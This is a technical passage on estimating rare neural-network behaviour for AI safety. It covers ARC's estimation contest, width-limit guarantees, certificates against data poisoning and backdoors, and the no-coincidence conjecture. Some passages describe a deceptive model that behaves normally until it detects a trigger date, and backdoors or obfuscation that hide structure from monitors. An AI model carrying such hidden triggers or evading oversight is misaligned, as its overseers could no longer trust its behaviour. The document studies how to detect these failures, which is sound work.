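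The results in the entrants' own write-ups favor running the network on sample inputs. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry, developed with Claude models, that propagates means, second moments and a compressed third cumulant, with some learned corrections. Its squared error was $1.5\times10^{-5}$. With the same amount of arithmetic, evenly spread sample inputs (quasi-Monte Carlo) reached $3.8\times10^{-6}$, which is 3.9 times lower. Removing a component of the entry that had no effect would have reduced this ratio to 1.35. If the sampler also skips neurons that never fire, the ratio is 7.9 with that component and 2.5 without it.

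Pepper also tested why the method falls short. Taking each neuron's third and fourth cumulants from a reference calculation reduced the error of a simpler version from about $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. The correction formulas therefore still work at depth 32, and the difficulty is getting accurate cumulants. Carrying the full third-order tensor would use 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. The compressed version fits the budget but explains only about half of the variance of the numbers it replaces, compared with 93% for the full tensor.

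skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, instead ran each network on 66,048 fixed inputs. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so it is enough to average over directions. The chosen directions give the exact average for every polynomial of degree up to five. This entry reports a score of $1.55\times10^{-7}$ on the public test networks, about 4 times better than the Monte Carlo reference and 13 times better than Pepper's. skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, took the same approach. When AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* appeared, the re-evaluation of Phase 1 entries on private networks was still in progress.

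These results count against the claim that cumulant propagation already beats sampling in deep networks of moderate width. They provide less evidence about rare events, where sampling performs worst, because the contest scores only average activations. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that, for those prizes, it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

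### Trained networks need an explanation

ARC regards random networks as the starting point for a broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture, it says, there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on any network of that kind, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. More precisely, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ the estimator

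- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs,
- has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, and
- is *mechanistic*.

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. An explanation that long could contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to handle a question chosen at random from a large family.

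"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the structure of the network and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that the default estimate for a network with $n$-bit inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$. The contest entries use fixed directions instead of random ones, but the method is still not mechanistic in this sense.

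The algorithm works for random weights because high-order cumulants are small, but training can make particular ones much more important. ARC hopes to supply "advice" specifying which cumulants to track, and to update it with every gradient step. One proposal is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to invert.

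*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an August 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, describes the intended use. ARC would monitor training, turn each new structure into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The overview argues that monitoring training is probably necessary, because cryptographers believe a finished program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond its input-output behavior. It also says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of turning structure into advice.

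Work on trained transformers has so far used other methods. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), defined *low-probability estimation* as estimating how often a model's output has a given property when that happens too rarely to measure by sampling. They tested methods for estimating how often transformers with one to four layers rank a particular token first, over a specified distribution of prompts. One method fits a Gaussian to the model's output scores and extrapolates into the tail, much like the simpler baseline in the threshold test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be extremely rare in testing but common later.

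*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting the event into levels. A probability of $10^{-9}$ could be the product of nine conditional probabilities of 0.1, each the chance of reaching the next level from the one before. This multiplication does not require independence, because each factor is conditional on the previous ones. The paper also introduces a scoring rule that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms across many orders of magnitude.

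### What weight sharing would change

Wu and colleagues list dependent weights as an open problem. They also mention a 2026 method by Kuang and Lin that propagates means and covariances through residual networks. The ARC overview suggests asking outside academics to extend the work to transformers. What follows is reasoning from the earlier derivations, not a published result.

The linear step uses the actual weights, so $W\Sigma W^\top$ is the correct covariance whether or not the network has used $W$ before. In a linear recurrence the estimate would stay exact after any number of steps, even though the width limit fails after about $\sqrt n$. But the proof that the neglected cumulants are small averages over each weight matrix while holding the cumulants of the earlier layers fixed, which is impossible if the same matrix produced them. The average then gains terms that pair a weight's use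 at one step with its use at another. These terms are probably small for a few steps, but may no longer be small near $\sqrt n$ steps, where nonlinear recurrences already grow faster than linear ones.

Estimating an output that combines several steps also requires the covariances between those steps. For 50 steps and width $n$, there are 1,275 covariance matrices in total, each of size $n$ by $n$. Similarly, estimating the output of a network that adds $W^\top\phi(Wx)$ to $x$ requires the covariance between the two terms, which contains the transpose correction.

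With a shared filter, the state includes every channel at every position, so for 256 channels on a 32-by-32 image, the covariance matrix has about 69 billion entries. If the image wraps around and all positions are statistically alike, the covariance between two positions depends only on their displacement, which leaves 67 million distinct entries. Under the same conditions, global average pooling does not reduce errors in the estimated means, because the shared filter produces the same error at every position. With separate filters, the errors would differ between positions and partly cancel.

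Attention is the hardest case, because the scores vary with the input even when the weights are fixed. If we return to the earlier example of one head and four uncorrelated tokens, with scores divided by $\sqrt n$, but instead fix the weights and draw the tokens at random, two output coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$ are nearly uncorrelated, but their variances rise and fall together as the attention weights change. Their fourth-order cumulant $\kappa(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2)$ is therefore about 0.0125, the variance of the sum of squared attention weights. This cumulant shrinks like $1/n$ in a fully connected network but stays the same at any width here, so tracking cumulants up to a fixed order would no longer guarantee a small error. It might be better to propagate cumulants with the scores held fixed and then average over the scores, although that average is high-dimensional for long prompts.

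## Judging a safety guarantee that rests on a width limit

A correct theorem can still be poor evidence for the claim "theory shows that this network will not do X". Most width limits describe random networks on inputs chosen in advance, while the claim may concern a trained network and an input chosen by an attacker. It helps to ask six questions in this order, because a mismatch early on can make the later answers irrelevant:

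1. Does the theorem concern random weights or these weights? A width limit gives the share of random networks that do X on a fixed input. It does not give the share of inputs on which one particular network does X.
2. Does it cover typical inputs or the worst one? A kernel describes inputs chosen without looking at the weights.
3. Does it describe the bulk of a distribution or its tail? Two distributions can be close overall and still differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values.
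4. Does it hold at initialization or after training? If it covers training, check whether it assumes fixed features or a fixed number of steps.
5. Is the error a number or only a rate? An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ could be $0.1/\sqrt n$ or $1{,}000/\sqrt n$.
6. Does the proof allow the reuse in this architecture? Transposed matrices, shared input and output embeddings, attention scores divided by $\sqrt n$ and very long recurrences all need special treatment.

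Some claims raise only a few of these questions. For example, a width limit may be enough to support the claim that gradients will not explode at the start of training, because that claim is about random weights and typical inputs.

### A one-in-a-million event at width 4,096

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and its output on some input is a standard Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. A developer claims that the output exceeds a danger threshold $t$ with probability below one in a million. The error bound of Agazzi and colleagues at width $n$ is $c/\sqrt n$, and $1/\sqrt{4096}$ is about 0.016. As an error in a probability, that is about 16,000 times the claimed one in a million, before multiplying by the unknown constant $c$.

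The bound actually concerns the Wasserstein distance, so it takes one more step to get a probability. Pair the network's output $f$ with a Gaussian $z$ as closely as possible. Then $f$ can exceed $t$ only if $z$ exceeds $t-s$ or the gap between them exceeds $s$, which gives

$$P(f>t)\;\le\;P(z>t-s)+\left(\frac{c_p}{s\sqrt n}\right)^{p}.$$

The constant $c_p$ depends on the order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance. With $p=1$ and $s=1$, the last term is $0.016\,c_1$. Even if $c_1$ were 1, reducing this term to one millionth would require a trillion neurons.

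A larger $p$ gives a much better bound. With a threshold of six standard deviations, $p=4$ and $s=1$, the Gaussian term is $2.9\times10^{-7}$ and the other term is $6\times10^{-8}\,c_4^4$. If $c_4$ were 1, the total would be $3.5\times10^{-7}$ and the claim would hold. If $c_4$ were 10, the total would be 0.0006, which is too large to support the claim. At this width, the claim follows only if $c_4$ is below about 1.9, and nobody has calculated $c_4$.

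Even with a known constant, the result would concern random networks on one fixed input, not a given network on varying inputs.

Checking that the outputs look Gaussian does not solve the tail problem either. In the earlier example with four tokens and eight attention heads, an output coordinate had an excess kurtosis of 0.03, which is very hard to detect. A Gaussian exceeds 4.75 standard deviations with a probability of one in a million, and this excess kurtosis raises that probability by more than half.

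### Testing a limit by simulation

Simulation can show whether a derivation is right about the bulk of the distribution at initialization. A reviewer can run the network at several widths, for example 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, with many random initializations at each, while keeping the inputs and the number of layers and steps fixed. The reviewer can then record the outputs on a few inputs and the average squared activation in each layer.

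The fitted slope of a log-log plot of the average kernel's error against width measures the rate of convergence. If the error stops falling, either the formula is wrong or only sampling noise remains. Averaging over four times as many networks distinguishes the two cases, because it halves the noise but leaves an error in the formula unchanged. The kernel's standard deviation across networks should also fall like $1/\sqrt n$ as the width $n$ grows.

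To test whether the outputs are Gaussian, one can measure their excess kurtosis across networks. With $R$ networks, the sampling error is about $\sqrt{24/R}$, so 400 networks could not reliably detect the value of 0.24 for a single attention head, but 10,000 could. The test should also cover weighted sums of the outputs on different inputs, because the output on each input can be Gaussian without the outputs being jointly Gaussian.

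**Self-averaging.** A reviewer can check whether the average squared activation varies less between networks as the width grows. If the variation levels off above zero, the kernel is random in the limit. In the attention example with eight heads, it levels off at about 10%.

If the same measurements match the theory on the untied copy but not on the original, the derivation has probably ignored the weight sharing. The small program that multiplied two vectors by one matrix had an output variance of 1.318, compared with 1 for its untied copy. With 1,000 networks of each kind, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.07, so the gap is easy to see.

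Agreement between the tied and untied versions applies only to the quantity measured and the lengths tested. For a linear recurrence with 4,096 neurons, the exact formula in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* gives an expected energy 0.3% higher than that of the untied copy after 32 steps. It is 82% higher after 128 steps and about 170 times as large after 256. The test should therefore include the longest sequence the claim covers.

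The untied copy is harder to interpret after training because it has more parameters as well as no weight sharing, and either could cause a difference in accuracy.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

Some guarantees based on the NTK do cover training and a worst-case attacker. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) certify that certain changes to the training data cannot alter a prediction. They apply the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A typical layer multiplies every node's vector by the same matrix and combines the results from neighboring nodes, so it shares weights much as a convolution does.

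The difficulty in certifying against poisoning is that each change to the data leads to a different trained network. The infinite-width limit makes this manageable. For a suitable loss, the trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classical classifier, that uses the NTK as its kernel. If the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1, the prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,\Theta(t,i),$$

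where $m$ is the number of labeled nodes and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ solve a convex optimization problem. The conditions for an optimal solution are equations and inequalities, so they can stand in for the whole training run. "The attacker changes the data, then the network trains" thus becomes a single optimization problem. A solver looks for the change that pushes the prediction furthest toward the other class. If the sign still does not flip, the prediction is certified.

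*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to attackers who flip training labels. Here the certificate is exact, so if it fails, a successful attack on the infinitely wide network exists. One test used a citation graph with 1,245 nodes, two classes and 20 labeled nodes. The table shows the percentage of 50 test predictions that are guaranteed to stay the same when the attacker must choose one set of flips for all of them.

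| Network | 1 label flipped | 2 labels flipped | 3 labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| The same with a linear activation | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Fully connected, ignoring the links | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The guarantees are much weaker if the attacker can choose different flips for each test node. With four flipped labels, none of the graph networks has any certified predictions against such an attacker, whereas the collective certificate still covers more than 40% of predictions for the architectures shown. On a harder dataset with six classes and 120 labels, one flip reduces the share of nodes that the graph convolutional network provably classifies correctly from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips reduce it to zero.

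The certificate of Gosch and colleagues covers both small changes to node features and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test node. Feature changes affect the kernel, so the method bounds each kernel entry separately. These bounds allow combinations of entries that no real attack could produce, which makes the certificate safe but sometimes too pessimistic. In their tests, it was tight for small changes and looser for large ones, but it still certified some predictions when the attacker could alter every labeled node.

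Both papers report results only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, they bound the difference between its output and that of the infinitely wide network by an unknown constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with high probability. At width 4,096, this bound is 0.13 times the constant. A certificate carries over only if the worst-case output is further from zero than the bound. Even if the constant were 1, reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about two million neurons per layer.

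Sabanayagam and colleagues also derive a more specific bound, which grows like $R^{3L+1}$, where $L$ is the depth and $R$ is how far the parameters may move during training. With four layers, doubling $R$ multiplies the bound by 8,192. They note that researchers have not worked out the constants, and call this an open question.

For small problems, one could check the guarantee directly by retraining a finite network on every possible attack. With 20 labels and at most two flips, there are only 210. Larger problems have too many attacks for this, but certificates are also hard to compute for them, because the running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues say their exact method is limited to graphs with a few thousand nodes.

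The certificates cover worst-case attacks, training and weight sharing, but they assume a fixed kernel, so they cannot rule out a backdoor in a network that learns new features from the poisoned data.

### When theory proves vulnerability

Theory about random networks can show that they are vulnerable to worst-case inputs. An *adversarial example* is a slightly altered input that changes a network's answer. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples near any given input.

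The clearest version of the theorem requires activations that are odd functions, such as tanh, and a random convolutional first layer whose weight distribution does not change under rotation. Gaussian weights satisfy this. The other layers can have any width, depth or weights, as long as they are independent of the first. The input has a vector of $d$ channels at each position, where $d$ is even. The proof has three steps:

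- Rotate the vectors at all positions in the same way. This has the same effect as rotating the filters, which does not change their distribution. The original input is therefore no more special to the network than any rotated copy.
- Because the activations are odd, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Half of the rotated copies therefore have outputs of at least zero and half have outputs of at most zero.
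- In high dimensions, any set containing half of all rotations comes close to nearly all the others. This is the isoperimetric inequality in the title. Most copies, and so probably the original input too, are close to one with the opposite sign.

Unlike most results about wide networks, this one has explicit constants. With 99% probability, the sign changes within a distance of

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{d-2}}\cdot\rho$$

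times the length of the input (unless the output is exactly zero). Here $\rho$ depends on how similar the vectors at different positions are. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction and about $1/\sqrt{\min(d,N)}$ for $N$ random vectors.

If a network's first layer reads a 224 by 224 pixel image in separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The distance is then between 3.4% and 47% of the image's length. Real patches resemble each other, which puts the distance nearer the upper end. If each position were a single pixel, there would be too few channels for the bound to be useful.

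Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of constant depth with Gaussian weights, but does not specify the constants. Neither proof shows how to find the adversarial examples, although Daniely cites earlier work in which a single gradient step finds them in fully connected networks.

A single linear neuron shows why this is compatible with a smooth kernel. Let its output be $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, with standard Gaussian weights and an input of length $\sqrt d$. Changing the input by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its length changes the output by about $\varepsilon$ if the direction is random, but by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ if the change is along $w$. For an image with $d = 150{,}528$ values, a change of 0.26% along $w$ is enough to reverse the sign of a typical output, while a random change of the same size does so only about 0.08% of the time. The kernel correctly predicts the effect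 of the random change, but an attacker would not choose the direction at random.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Proving that a network never does X may be too ambitious. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes the weaker goal of explaining why something that looks like an extraordinary coincidence is true.

The original conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits without losing information. A circuit is exceptional if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is roughly $e^{-1000}$.

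The conjecture is that some fast verifier takes a circuit and a short piece of advice as input and meets two conditions. It must accept every exceptional circuit when given some suitable advice, and it must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice does not have to be a proof, because the verifier is allowed to be wrong about some circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for neural networks that could replace the circuits. They need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. If each layer keeps the variance at 1 and there are no biases, two uncorrelated inputs have correlation

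$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]}$$

after the next layer, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU this is the 0.318 found in the first example, and adding layers raises it toward 1. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU gives it mean zero, and each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations between different inputs fade with depth exactly when the activation is nonlinear and has mean zero. Tanh qualifies, but ordinary ReLU does not.

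Their version of the conjecture uses random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and depth proportional to $\log n$. A network is exceptional if no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate.

This version needs a small change. Each of the $2^n$ inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. If different inputs were independent apart from the symmetry of tanh, about 37% of random networks would have none, and a verifier could not accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would raise the expected number of qualifying inputs to $2^{n/2}$, which should make networks with none rare.

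Confirming that they are so rare would run into the tail problem. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They say neural networks may need exponentially large width to match that bound.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If it is true and the verifier is accurate, rare behavior leaves structure that an algorithm can check. If it is false, inscrutable networks may be common. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees that the advice exists but not that anyone can find it.

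### Can structure always be found?

The strongest argument for analytic guarantees is that when an independence assumption fails badly, the cause can be identified and included in the calculation. In wide random networks, for example, adding the covariances between steps corrects the variance of a residual recurrence, and the transpose rule supplies the term that the gradient independence assumption leaves out.

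ARC illustrates the general argument with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts that the circuit outputs 1 for 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, the estimator can use an explanation of that reuse to correct its answer without running the circuit. Alternatively, only ten of the bits may affect the output, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The figure then has no deeper explanation, but given which bits matter, the estimator can find it by trying all 1,024 combinations.

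The strongest argument against relying on such a guarantee is that training creates the structure that matters for safety. Both corrections for wide random networks can be read off the architecture, because the program shows where each matrix appears, but it does not show a learned plan to behave well until a certain date. If the estimator misses such a plan, it assumes independence, and its answer may be falsely reassuring, as in the earlier example of three rare conditions that always occur together.

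People can also hide structure on purpose, either with the cryptographic obfuscation mentioned earlier or by planting undetectable backdoors. Dunbar and Aaronson cite earlier work on such backdoors.

ARC responds with a plan to monitor training. Under the version of its matching sampling principle that ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. The explainer gets the same random seed, can follow each step, and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

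This would answer the obfuscation argument for a developer who controls the whole training run, because the explainer could record structure before anything hides it, but it would not help someone who receives only the finished weights. In its August 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center calls many of its ideas about finding structure half-baked and says that continued failure to produce good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

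Another objection is that the probability of catastrophe depends on which inputs the model will meet, and developers can learn that only from data. The overview accepts sampling here because training optimizes the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing optimizes nature's parameters that way. That is reasonable for ordinary use but not for attackers, who choose inputs to cause failures. ARC's proposed training scheme partly addresses this by searching for the input distributions on which catastrophes are most likely and training the model against them. The estimator would then have to stay accurate on distributions selected to be difficult.

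The argument that failures have findable causes is convincing for random networks, but the objections are currently stronger for trained networks, because no one has shown that the method can find an important learned structure. A small but convincing demonstration would be to train a network with a rare failure, build an explanation during training, and correctly predict the failure rate before the failure appears in any sample. A harder version would let a second team try to hide the failure from the explainer.
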